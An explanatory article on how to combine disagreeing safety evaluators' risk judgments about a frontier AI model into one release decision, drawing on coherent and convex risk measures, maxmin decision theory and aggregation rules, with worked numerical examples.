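# Combining disagreeing safety evaluators' risk judgments into one deployment decision

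## The release decision and the ways evaluators can disagree

Combining risk judgments means turning several assessments of the same AI model into one decision about whether to release it. The problem arises with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers, outside testing groups and government bodies may all examine such a model before its public release, and they can disagree about how dangerous it is. Most of the theory comes from two older fields. Mathematical finance studies how to reduce an uncertain loss to a single number that a bank or its regulator can act on. Decision theory studies rational choice, including choice by someone who has several probability models and no sure way to pick the right one.

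### Who assesses a model and who decides

An evaluator here is any body whose risk judgment enters the decision, whether it works for the developer, a government or neither. The developer's own staff usually assess the model first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the usual process among its member developers. Internal teams test whether the model has crossed a dangerous level of capability. If it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the Forum's view, outside assessments can complement this work but do not replace it.

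Outside testers tend to specialize. SecureBio looks at biological misuse, Irregular at cyberattacks, and METR, a nonprofit, at risks such as AI systems automating AI research. Governments also test models. Britain does this through its AI Security Institute, and in the United States a 2026 executive order set up a classified assessment of cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for this assessment and decides which models meet it. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners.

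The developer normally makes the final decision. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level it had given no earlier model, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI was both one of the evaluators and the decision maker. California's frontier AI law leaves that arrangement largely in place. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that under the law, companies design their own risk management and public bodies get the power to verify their claims.

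An evaluator without a vote can still have considerable influence, because its findings may lead the developer to change the model. In one such case, documented in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported four days later that one variant rarely refused a dangerous kind of request. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the public release followed on November 17. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers, in turn, can substantially shape the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

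A release is a single event, however many evaluators judge the model. A developer cannot release a model to people who trust one evaluator and withhold it from people who trust another, and a cyberattack that the model makes possible may hit people who trusted neither. Staged release reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options, but someone still has to accept or refuse each one. Leaving the decision open has the same effect as refusing, because the model stays unreleased.

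### A release as an uncertain loss

A state of the world is one way things could turn out after the release, described in enough detail to determine the harm and benefit that result. Exactly one state will occur. Each evaluator assigns probabilities to the states, and these add up to 1. The net loss in a state is the harm minus the benefit, so a negative net loss is a gain. Withholding the model has a net loss of zero.

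Expected net loss is the average of the net losses, with each state weighted by its probability. With three states it is

E[X] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃,

where the x's are net losses and the p's are one evaluator's probabilities. An evaluator who goes by this number alone accepts a release when it is zero or less. Developers already reason in these terms, though often in words: one of the claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that "Expected harm from known misalignment is low."

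The following example uses invented numbers. A release can go well, lead to a misuse incident that the developer contains, or lead to a catastrophe. Three evaluators, A, B and C, agree on the net loss from each outcome but disagree about the probabilities.

| State | Net loss | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All goes well | −10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Contained misuse incident | 40 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
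| Catastrophe | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Expected net loss | | −8.04 | −2.7 | 14.2 |

For C, the sum is 0.90 × (−10) + 0.08 × 40 + 0.02 × 1,000 = −9 + 3.2 + 20 = 14.2. A and B accept the release and C rejects it.

All three think the release will most likely go well. They disagree about the bottom row of probabilities, where small differences can change the decision. Suppose B keeps the chance of a contained incident at 0.045 and moves probability from the good state to the catastrophe. B's expected net loss reaches zero when the probability of catastrophe is about 0.0077, so the decision depends on whether the true probability is above or below that figure, which is very hard to find out. Even a hundred comparable releases without a catastrophe would favor B's 0.005 over C's 0.02 by a factor of only about 4.6. No developer has a record like that for a new kind of model, and Ziosi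 and colleagues note that relevant historical data do not exist for some dangers, such as losing control of an AI system.

### Four sources of disagreement

A, B and C disagree in the simplest way, by giving different probabilities to the same states. Real evaluators may also differ in how cautious they are, how bad they think particular harms would be, and which question they are trying to answer. It helps to distinguish these disagreements because they need different remedies.

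#### Different probabilities

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ambiguous evidence explains this disagreement better than lack of access does, since METR had read a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain.

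Evaluators can also disagree about what public test scores mean. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, interpreted the similar scores as a sign of lost ground, reasoning that such tests become more misleading over time while the challenge grows.

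Sometimes, though, evaluators disagree because one has seen less than another. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the developer's own document. Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) it says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Sharing information should reduce disagreements that come from missing information, but it may do little when evaluators have read the same files and drawn different conclusions.

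#### Different caution

Expected net loss is the same for a one-in-200 chance of losing 1,000 as for a certain loss of 5. Many people would not consider the two equally bad, and evaluators who agree on every probability can still disagree about this.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary results, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A company can say that about a possibility it considers fairly unlikely. Another developer with the same results and probabilities might wait to act until the Critical level looked more likely than not. Differences in safety margins can also lead two companies to reach opposite verdicts from the same score and threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to build a margin into their risk thresholds, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often fail to do so.

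A fourth evaluator in the example could use the same probabilities as B but require an expected net loss of −5 or lower, to leave room for error. This evaluator would reject the release that B accepts, because its expected net loss is −2.7.

#### Different values

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Two evaluators could agree on how many attacks the safeguards would prevent and how much defensive work they would obstruct, yet disagree about whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Comparing different kinds of harm is harder. Ziosi and colleagues list economic damage, physical harm, erosion of trust and rights violations, and observe that these may seem impossible to measure on one scale.

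The table hides this problem because it uses the same net losses for every evaluator. If B assigned the catastrophe a net loss above 1,540, B would also reject the release, even with the same probabilities.

#### Different questions

Evaluators sometimes appear to disagree only because they are assessing different things. A capability test measures what a model can do, a safeguard test measures how well its protections hold, and an assessment of remaining risk estimates the harm to expect after the model is released with those protections in place. Only the risk assessment bears directly on the release decision.

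SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much results can depend on a model's safeguards. One test measured whether the model could help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. A variant with no biological safeguards refused nothing and scored 69.8%. An early variant with its safeguards only partly switched off refused 2.1% of requests, and every variant with the full production safeguards refused 100%. Two readers could cite these figures accurately and still disagree about release, if one focused on the 69.8% score and the other on the 100% refusal rate. An average of the two figures would not apply to any version of the model. Safeguard settings also matter when reading the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), because the institute switched off the cyber safeguards and warns that its results do not reflect performance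 in public deployment.

A mismatch between evaluators' tests can be harder to spot. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges but none in the hardest tier, and that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI rated the same model Critical partly because, in expert-led tests, it had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system. These findings about capability may partly conflict, but Irregular and OpenAI ran different tests, and "hardened" need not have meant the same thing in both.

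A reviewer may also be judging whether an argument supports its conclusion. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* held that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion, in part because a staff survey used in the report provided little evidence about overall risk. Someone can hold that view and still believe the risk is low, so it would be a mistake to enter it in a table like the one above as a high probability of catastrophe.

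A decision maker who collects only yes-or-no verdicts cannot tell which of these sources produced a rejection. C rejects the release, as do B's more cautious double and a B who dreads the catastrophe more. Further testing might change C's judgment, but the other two already accept B's probabilities and would need a reason to change their margin or their values.

### What a coherent rule should deliver

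Suppose the evaluators are all judging the remaining risk of a particular version of the model under particular conditions of access. A combining rule turns their judgments into one verdict. That verdict should depend on what they report, not on who speaks first or how the outcomes are described. For example, splitting "contained misuse incident" into a cyber incident and a biological one should not change the verdict if the total probability and the losses stay the same.

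If all the evaluators reject a release for the same reasons, the rule should not approve it. Making a release worse in one state and better in none should never turn a rejection into an acceptance. If a full rollout is acceptable, a trial with a tenth of the gains and a tenth of the losses in every state should be too. When new test results arrive, any change in the combined judgment should be explainable by the evaluators' own revisions.

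How far each evaluator is from the line should also matter. B accepts narrowly, at −2.7, and C rejects by a wide margin, at 14.2. A majority vote would release the model two to one, and would still do so if C's figure were 140.

A usable rule also has to specify how much one dissenter counts, and it should do so openly, before anyone knows which evaluator will dissent. If C can block the release alone, the developer avoids a disaster when only C has understood the danger, but it also forgoes every release that the most pessimistic evaluator opposes. If A and B can outvote C, the developer can go ahead with those releases, but it risks a disaster when only C has understood the danger.

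## Expressing one evaluator's judgment as a risk measure

A, B and C have so far scored the release by expected net loss, which does not allow for caution. A risk measure, written ρ, is a more general way to score a release. It turns an uncertain net loss X into one number, ρ(X), which is the guaranteed reduction in loss needed to make the release acceptable. If ρ(X) is zero or less, the release is acceptable as it stands. Expected net loss is the simplest risk measure.

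In banking, a risk measure gives the amount of capital a regulator would require a bank to hold against a risky position. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that such a measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent.

### The axioms

In *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021) state the axioms with losses as positive numbers. They include three of the axioms in their definition of a risk measure and describe those three as broadly accepted.

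Monotonicity means that if X is at least as large as Y in every state, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). If a developer weakens a safeguard so that the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,200 instead of 1,000, and nothing else changes, no evaluator's risk score may fall.

Translation invariance means that ρ(X − m) = ρ(X) − m for every fixed number m. Adding a benefit of m in every state lowers the risk by exactly m. C's score is 14.2, so an extra benefit of 14.2 in every state, including the catastrophe, would be just enough for C to accept.

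Normalization means that ρ(0) = 0, so withholding the model has zero risk. B's more cautious double, who demands an expected net loss of −5 or lower, violates this axiom. The double's score is E[X] + 5, which is 5 for withholding, so the double finds even withholding unacceptable. To satisfy normalization, a safety margin must be zero when X = 0. The double could add such a margin by also considering probability models more pessimistic than B's.

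Convexity concerns mixtures. For any weight λ between 0 and 1,

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y).

The mixture is a release whose net loss in each state is the weighted average of the net losses of X and Y. If Y means withholding the release, the condition becomes ρ(λX) ≤ λρ(X), so a tenth-size trial of an acceptable release is also acceptable. Castagnoli and colleagues call measures with this weaker property star-shaped.

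Positive homogeneity makes that last relation an equality: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every positive λ, including those above 1. A convex measure with this property is called coherent. Under a coherent measure, an acceptable release stays acceptable at a thousand times the stakes, which Föllmer and Weber (2015) consider questionable even in finance (*The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*). *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) introduced convex measures as a more general class that does not require positive homogeneity. The case for dropping the requirement seems at least as good for AI, because a government that could cope with one serious cyberattack might not cope with a hundred at once.

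### Acceptance sets

The acceptance set of ρ consists of every net loss X with ρ(X) ≤ 0. This set determines the scores, because ρ(X) is the smallest m for which X − m is in the set. By translation invariance, ρ(X − m) equals ρ(X) − m, which is at most zero exactly when m is at least ρ(X).

An evaluator can also start from the set of net losses it would accept. Suppose a regulator accepts sure losses only up to some finite limit, and accepts any net loss that is at least as good in every state as one it already accepts. The "smallest m" formula then produces a monotone and translation-invariant score, which gives back the same set as long as the regulator includes the borderline cases. Starting from the set could be easier for a regulator than choosing a formula, since it only has to decide which releases to allow.

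The shape of the set determines which further axioms hold. The measure is convex if every mixture of two acceptable releases is acceptable. This is because subtracting ρ(X) from X and ρ(Y) from Y leaves both with a risk of zero, so any mixture of the results is acceptable. Translation invariance lets us add the subtracted amounts back, which gives the convexity inequality. The measure is coherent if, in addition, multiplying an acceptable release by any positive number leaves it acceptable.

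### Risk as a maximum over probability models

Every convex risk measure, under mild continuity conditions, has what mathematicians call a dual representation:

ρ(X) = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − α(Q) }.

Here Q is a probability model, E_Q[X] is the expected net loss under it, and α(Q) is its penalty. The evaluator works out the expected net loss under each model, subtracts that model's penalty, and takes the highest result. Models the evaluator finds less plausible get higher penalties, and normalization makes the lowest penalty zero.

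Suppose there are only two states, in which the release either goes well (−10) or ends in catastrophe (1,000). A model is then a single number q, the probability of catastrophe, and the expected net loss is −10 + 1,010q. An evaluator thinks q = 0.005 most plausible and gives it no penalty, gives q = 0.02 a penalty of 12, and rules out everything else with an infinite penalty. The expected net loss minus the penalty is −4.95 for the first model and 10.2 − 12 = −1.8 for the second. The risk is the higher of the two, −1.8, so the evaluator accepts. If the second model's penalty were 5, the risk would be 5.2 and the evaluator would reject.

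If every gain and loss doubles while the penalty stays at 12, the first model yields −9.9 and the second yields 20.4 − 12 = 8.4, so the evaluator rejects the doubled release. This measure is convex but not coherent. In a coherent measure, every penalty is zero or infinite, so the evaluator uses the highest expected net loss over a set of priors.

The two-state case also shows where the formula comes from. Each release is a point in a plane, with its loss in the good state on one axis and its loss in the catastrophe on the other. The acceptance set is a region of that plane. If it is convex and includes its boundary, the straight lines that touch it without cutting through it describe it completely. Each line has an equation that weights the two losses. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, and we can rescale them to add up to 1, so they are probabilities.

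A release is therefore acceptable exactly when E_Q[X] ≤ α(Q) for every Q, where α(Q) is the highest expected net loss under Q among acceptable releases. So X − m is acceptable exactly when m is at least E_Q[X] − α(Q) for every Q, and the smallest such m is the maximum in the formula.

These models follow from the evaluator's pattern of acceptances and rejections, so the evaluator need not have had any of them in mind. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Ang, Sun and Yao, 2015) notes that a version of the result for finitely many states existed long before anyone defined coherent measures.

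### Value-at-Risk, Expected Shortfall and the entropic measure

Three standard risk measures start from one probability model, P, but treat bad outcomes differently. All three are law-invariant, meaning they depend only on the distribution of losses under P. The table applies them to the three-state example, using each evaluator's probabilities as P.

| Measure | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
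| Expected net loss | −8.04 | −2.7 | 14.2 |
| Value-at-Risk, 5% level | −10 | −10 | 40 |
| Expected Shortfall, 5% level | 29.2 | 136 | 424 |
| Entropic measure, γ = 0.001 | −7.28 | 0.97 | 28.3 |

Value-at-Risk at level λ is the smallest m such that the probability of a net loss above m is at most λ. B gives the two bad states a combined probability of exactly 5%, so B's Value-at-Risk at the 5% level is −10, and B accepts. At the 1% level it rises to 40, the loss from a contained incident. Increasing the loss from the catastrophe, even to a million, would change neither value.

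Value-at-Risk also fails convexity. Suppose two independent releases each have a 96% chance of gaining 10 and a 4% chance of losing 1,000. At the 5% level, each scores −10. In a half-and-half mixture, the chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, and one failure produces a net loss of 495. The mixture therefore scores 495, although each release alone is acceptable. Föllmer and Weber describe Value-at-Risk as the industry standard despite these defects.

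Expected Shortfall at level λ is the average net loss over the worst λ of the probability. For B at 5%, that covers both bad states:

(0.045 × 40 + 0.005 × 1,000) / 0.05 = 136.

Expected Shortfall is coherent. Its set of priors contains every model in which no state has more than 1/λ times its probability under P. At the 5% level, 1/λ is 20, so B has to consider a model in which a contained incident has probability 0.9, a catastrophe 0.1 and a good outcome zero. The expected net loss under that model is 36 + 100 = 136, the same figure.

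This is a very strict standard for a release that B expects to go well 95% of the time, and even A rejects the release under it. B would accept only if the average covered at least the worst 73% of the probability. At the 25% level, the factor is 4, which is just enough for B's set to include C's model, and B's score is 19.2. *A theory for combinations of risk measures* (Righi, 2018) gives the two extremes. The set for expected loss contains only P, and the set for maximum loss contains every model that assigns zero probability to any event to which P assigns zero probability.

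The entropic measure is

ρ(X) = (1/γ) log E_P[e^(γX)],

where γ is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. Large losses count for more than their share because of the exponential. For B, with γ = 0.001, the expectation is

0.95e^(−0.01) + 0.045e^(0.04) + 0.005e ≈ 1.000975,

which gives a score of about 0.97, so B now narrowly rejects. With γ = 0.005 the score is about 106. As γ approaches zero the score approaches the expected net loss, and as γ grows it approaches the worst possible loss, 1,000.

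In the dual representation, the penalty is the relative entropy of Q with respect to P, divided by γ. Relative entropy measures how far Q departs from P. At γ = 0.001, the model that determines B's score has a 1.36% chance of catastrophe, an expected net loss of 6.05 and a penalty of 5.08. This risk measure is convex but not coherent.

### The same formulas in decision theory

Decision theorists arrived at these formulas by asking what a reasonable person's preferences look like when probabilities are uncertain. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in 1989 that preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when they follow maxmin expected utility. Someone with such preferences computes an option's expected utility under each prior in a set and judges the option by the lowest result.

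If utility is linear, so that a net loss of x has utility −x, the lowest expected utility of a release is the negative of its highest expected net loss. This highest expected net loss is a coherent risk measure, so the release with the highest minimum expected utility is also the one with the lowest coherent risk, and the rest of the ranking matches in the same way.

One of their axioms, uncertainty aversion, corresponds to convexity. It requires that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. Föllmer and Weber illustrate it with two bets, one for and one against an event of unknown probability. If a fair coin decides which bet to take, the chance of winning is one half whether or not the event happens, so the unknown probability no longer matters.

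Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, gave the more general version. Their variational preferences rank options by the minimum over models p of E_p[u] + c(p), where u is utility and c represents the decision maker's attitude to uncertain probabilities. With linear utility, c is the penalty in the dual representation, and the ranking matches a convex risk measure. Maxmin is the case in which c is always zero or infinite. Using relative entropy as the penalty gives the entropic measure, which Hansen and Sargent used in macroeconomics to represent a decision maker who has one model and fears that it is wrong.

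The two theories differ on whether changing the stakes can reverse a ranking. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in any proportions, never reverses their ranking. Variational preferences allow a reversal when the proportions change, as with the evaluator who preferred the two-state release to withholding but rejected it at double the size.

Linear utility assumes that net loss is measured on a scale where a loss twice as large is twice as bad. An evaluator who rejects this assumption can convert losses into utilities before applying ρ, but then a sure benefit of m no longer lowers the risk by exactly m.

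### Do the axioms fit a model release?

#### Offsetting a catastrophe

If C received the extra benefit of 14.2, C would accept a release in which the catastrophe still caused a net loss of 985.8. A bank can hold capital that is there whatever happens, but it is much less clear what a developer could add. A compensation fund cannot bring back the dead, and many of a model's benefits would not arrive if the catastrophe happened.

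This objection is partly aimed at the wrong axiom. Any monotone acceptance set that meets the conditions above produces a translation-invariant score, so translation invariance fixes the unit of the scores without further restricting which releases an evaluator accepts. Dropping it would still allow benefits to offset harms. Subtracting 1,000 from the net loss in every state of the example leaves no state with a net loss, so monotonicity and normalization already make the release acceptable. Someone who thinks no benefit could make up for a catastrophe is rejecting the single scale of harm and benefit, and needs a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe.

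The unit does matter when someone averages or compares the scores of several evaluators, so a weaker axiom may still be worth having. One candidate is cash-subadditivity, under which a sure benefit of m lowers the risk by at most m. El Karoui and Ravanelli introduced it in 2009 to deal with uncertain interest rates. Centrone, Hitaj and colleagues (2026), in *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications*, combine it with quasi-convexity, which requires only that a mixture be no riskier than the riskier of its parts. Their dual representation replaces the subtraction of a penalty with a general increasing function of the expected loss under each model.

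It makes sense to weaken translation invariance and convexity together because, as Ang and colleagues note, the first follows from the second if a sure loss of c always has a risk of c. Suppose a mixture gives weight 1 − t to X and weight t to a sure loss of c/t. By convexity, its risk is at most (1 − t)ρ(X) + c. As t shrinks to zero, the mixture approaches X + c, so if ρ is continuous, ρ(X + c) is at most ρ(X) + c. The same argument starting from X + c and a sure gain of c gives the reverse inequality. An evaluator who gives up translation invariance therefore has to give up convexity too, or assign some sure losses a risk different from their size.

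#### Releases that cannot be partial

Convexity and positive homogeneity relate the risk of a release to the risk of mixtures and scaled versions of it. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can approximate these by limiting who uses the model and how much. Under the entropic measure with γ = 0.001, B rejects the full release but would accept it at up to about 79% of its size. Föllmer and Weber describe a family of indices based on this largest acceptable size, which suit staged release better than measuring risk by a sure benefit does.

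A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, has no such option. Anyone can copy the file, so the developer cannot limit the release to 79% or take it back, and its only choices are X and zero.

Even a hosted trial may not shrink every gain and loss of the full release by the same factor, and the scaling axioms cover only trials that do. Suppose a tenth of the users get access. If every gain and loss shrinks to a tenth, B's entropic score is −0.24 and the trial is acceptable. But one malicious user may be enough to cause a full-sized catastrophe. If the bad outcomes keep their size and become a tenth as likely, while the gain when all goes well falls to 1, B's score is 0.05 and B rejects the trial.

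One reply is that the mixtures in decision theory are lotteries, and a developer could toss a coin to decide whether to publish weights. This keeps convexity without requiring partial releases, but only if the evaluator judges the lottery state by state and counts a half chance of losing 1,000 as a loss of 500, which again assumes linear utility. The reply is also of little use to a developer that would never make this decision at random.

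The usual defense of convexity in finance is diversification. Moresco, Righi and Pesenti (2026), in *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets*, accept that defense for risk measures but note that combining positions can increase uncertainty. Someone may know the exact distribution of each of two losses and still not know how the losses are related. Similarly, two models that evaluators have tested separately might be more dangerous in the hands of an attacker who can use both. A convex measure can allow for this if its probability models cover what can happen when both are used together.

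Both 2026 papers study robust risk measures, which take the highest score over a set of possible versions of X. If every net loss might be too low by as much as 5, the robust version of B's expected net loss is E[X] + 5, which is the rule B's cautious double uses. The double can then restore normalization by exempting withholding, whose net loss is zero by definition. Quasi-convexity does not solve the problem of published weights, because it is also a condition on mixtures.

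An evaluator of published weights can instead defend the dual representation directly. The evaluator can reasonably consider several probability models, penalize the less plausible ones and prepare for the worst case after those penalties, whether or not partial release is possible. Convexity then follows mathematically, and the evaluator has to justify the choice of models and penalties.

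## Averages, medians, the strictest evaluator and the most lenient

Once each evaluator has scored a release, the decision maker needs to combine the scores into one number. Four simple rules are to take the average, the median, the highest or the lowest score. Evaluators A, B and C estimate expected net losses of −8.04, −2.7 and 14.2. With these scores, the decision maker would approve the release using the median or the lowest score, but reject it using the average or the highest.

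| Rule | Combined score | Verdict | Accepts when | Always keeps convexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal average | 1.15 | Reject | The margins of those who accept cover the shortfalls of those who reject | Yes |
| Median | −2.7 | Accept | At least two of the three accept | No |
| Strictest evaluator | 14.2 | Reject | All accept | Yes |
| Most lenient evaluator | −8.04 | Accept | At least one accepts | No |

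The average needs numerical scores that measure net loss in the same unit, while the other three rules could work from yes-or-no answers. If C used a unit half as large, C's score would double to 28.4 and the average would rise to 5.89, but the other three verdicts would not change.

Righi works out which axioms the combined score inherits from the evaluators' own risk measures. Monotonicity carries over if raising one evaluator's score never lowers the combined score. Translation invariance carries over if adding the same amount to every score adds that amount to the combined score, and positive homogeneity carries over if doubling every score doubles it. The average, median, maximum and minimum all meet these conditions. Convexity carries over if the combining rule is monotone and convex, which is true of the average and the maximum but not of the median or the minimum.

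### The average and the linear pool

A's and B's scores add up to −10.74 and C's is 14.2, so the equal-weight average is above zero and the decision is to reject. The decision would be to accept if C's score were 10.74 or less, or if C had less than about 27% of the weight and A and B shared the rest equally. With equal weights, the result also depends on who is on the panel. Adding two evaluators with the same probabilities as A would lower the average to −2.52, although they might know nothing that A doesn't.

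The linear pool averages the evaluators' probabilities instead of their scores. With equal weights, it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9433, a contained incident 0.048 and a catastrophe 0.0087. The expected net loss under these probabilities is

−9.43 + 1.92 + 8.67 ≈ 1.15,

the same as the average of the three scores. This always happens with expected loss, because each score is a sum of net losses multiplied by probabilities, and it makes no difference whether we average before or after adding up. A decision maker who averages expected losses therefore acts like one evaluator who holds the pooled probabilities.

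The two methods give different results under a more cautious measure, Expected Shortfall at the 5% level. The three individual values were 29.2, 136 and 424, which average 196.4, while the pool's was 206.4. Righi reports that, in general, when evaluators apply the same law-invariant convex measure to different probabilities, the pool scores at least as high as the average, and expected loss is the only such measure for which the two are always equal. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) confirms the inequality for spectral measures, which are weighted averages of Expected Shortfall at different levels.

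This is consistent with convexity, which rewards mixing losses rather than probability models. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) points out that mixing two losses is diversification, which reduces variability, while mixing two probability models is like throwing a die to decide which one applies, which increases variability. The pool includes the uncertainty about which evaluator is right, and a cautious risk measure counts that uncertainty as added risk.

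Value-at-Risk follows neither pattern, as *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes. At the 5% level, A, B and C score −10, −10 and 40, an average of 6.67, while their pooled probabilities give a score of 40. At the 6% level the separate scores are the same, but the pooled score drops to −10, because the pooled probability of the two bad states is 5.67%, which lies between the two levels. A small change of level could therefore reverse the decision when probabilities are pooled before Value-at-Risk is applied.

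Averaging scores has the advantage that the evaluators need not share a risk measure. If all their measures are convex, so is the average, and Righi gives its penalty. For two evaluators with weights w₁ and w₂, it is

α(Q) = min { w₁α₁(Q₁) + w₂α₂(Q₂) : w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ = Q }.

We choose the pair of models, one for each evaluator, with the lowest average penalty among all pairs that average to Q.

In the earlier two-state example, the evaluator considered only two probabilities of catastrophe, q = 0.005 with no penalty and q = 0.02 with a penalty. A penalty of 12 gave a score of −1.8, and a penalty of 5 gave 5.2. If one evaluator uses 12 and a second uses 5, their scores average 1.7. Under the formula, q = 0.02 requires both evaluators to use 0.02, so its penalty is the average, 8.5. Subtracting this from the expected net loss of 10.2 again gives 1.7. But q = 0.0125 now has a finite penalty too,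 although both evaluators had ruled it out. The lowest average penalty for it is 2.5, which comes from assigning 0.005 to the first evaluator and 0.02 to the second. For coherent measures the penalties disappear, and the combined set of priors contains every average of one prior from each evaluator's set.

### The median

Castagnoli and colleagues imagine a supervising agency with a board of experts, each of whom proposes a convex risk measure. The agency could average them, but one outlier can move an average a long way, so people often prefer the median. In the example, the median would stay at −2.7 whether C reported 14.2, 140 or a million.

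The median protects the decision maker if C has made a gross error. But C cannot change the result by making its warning more serious, even if C alone has understood the danger. With an odd number of evaluators, the median always gives the same verdict as a majority vote.

The median also breaks convexity. Suppose that three evaluators go by expected net loss and that two releases get these scores:

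| Release | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Third evaluator | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | −1 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Half of each | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The median rule accepts X and Y but rejects their mixture. X might have a cyber weakness that only the third evaluator takes seriously, and Y a biological weakness that only the second does. The second and third evaluators would then both see a serious problem in the mixture, and they are a majority.

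A developer could exploit this by submitting the two halves separately. Half of X scores −0.5, −0.5 and 2.5, and half of Y scores −0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, so both pass. Submitted together, they fail. Under the average, X and Y each score 1, so each fails on its own. If the evaluators' measures are coherent and the losses from two releases simply add up, neither the average nor the strictest-evaluator rule can approve the releases separately and reject them together.

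### The strictest evaluator

The strictest-evaluator rule accepts a release exactly when every evaluator accepts it, so adding an evaluator can shrink the set of accepted releases but never enlarge it. Any release that passes this rule also passes the average, median and most-lenient rules.

The rule preserves convexity and gives each model the lowest penalty that any evaluator gives it. In the two-state example, q = 0.02 keeps its penalty of 5, and the combined score is 5.2. Righi shows that, for coherent measures, the combined set of priors contains every model in any evaluator's set and all mixtures of these models. A, B and C have one model each, so the combined set consists of their linear pools under every possible choice of weights. The worst pool puts all the weight on C. Each of the three evaluators goes by expected loss, but the combined decision maker has the maxmin preferences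 of Gilboa and Schmeidler. A narrower set of weights would make that decision maker less extreme.

*Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (Mao, Wang and Wu, 2023) describes international rules under which banks assess their trading losses in several stressed scenarios, including one based on data from the 2007 financial crisis, and combine the results by a worst-case approach.

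Mao and colleagues also propose a stricter alternative to taking the worst score, in which the decision maker builds one distribution of losses that is at least as bad as every evaluator's and scores that. Suppose a fourth evaluator, D, gives a contained incident a probability of 0.15 and a catastrophe 0.001. D's expected net loss is −1.49, so C remains the strictest, at 14.2. But D gives the two bad outcomes a combined probability of 0.151, against C's 0.10, while C gives catastrophe a higher probability. A distribution with D's combined probability and C's probability of catastrophe has an expected net loss of 16.75. This method gives the decision maker a single model to use for other purposes, such as simulation, but the model combines the worst parts of two views that may be incompatible, and neither C nor D believes it.

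### The most lenient evaluator

The most-lenient-evaluator rule makes the combined acceptance set the union of the evaluators' sets. Like the median, this rule can break convexity. If three evaluators score X at −1, 5 and 5, and Y at 5, 5 and −1, then the first accepts X and the third accepts Y. An equal mix of X and Y scores 2, 5 and 2, so no evaluator accepts it.

Taking the lowest score can make sense when the decision maker can choose among ways of mitigating a risk, a case Castagnoli and colleagues consider. If one evaluator scores a release under several possible safeguards, the lowest score is the relevant one because the developer can choose the safeguard that produced it. It is hard to see why one favorable opinion should settle a disagreement between evaluators, though, because the developer cannot choose whether A or C is right.

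Their other case is the European Central Bank's asset purchase program. National central banks buy bonds and share part of any loss from a default, while the bank that bought the bonds bears the rest. Castagnoli and colleagues ask how much capital to hold against a purchase. If all the banks shared losses fully, the highest of their requirements would satisfy everyone. If they shared nothing, the European Central Bank could assign the purchase to the national bank with the lowest requirement, which would then bear any loss. This argument for using the lowest requirement does not carry over to most model releases, because the evaluator who thinks the danger is small does not take on other people's losses. The argument would need some arrangement for splitting or transferring the loss.

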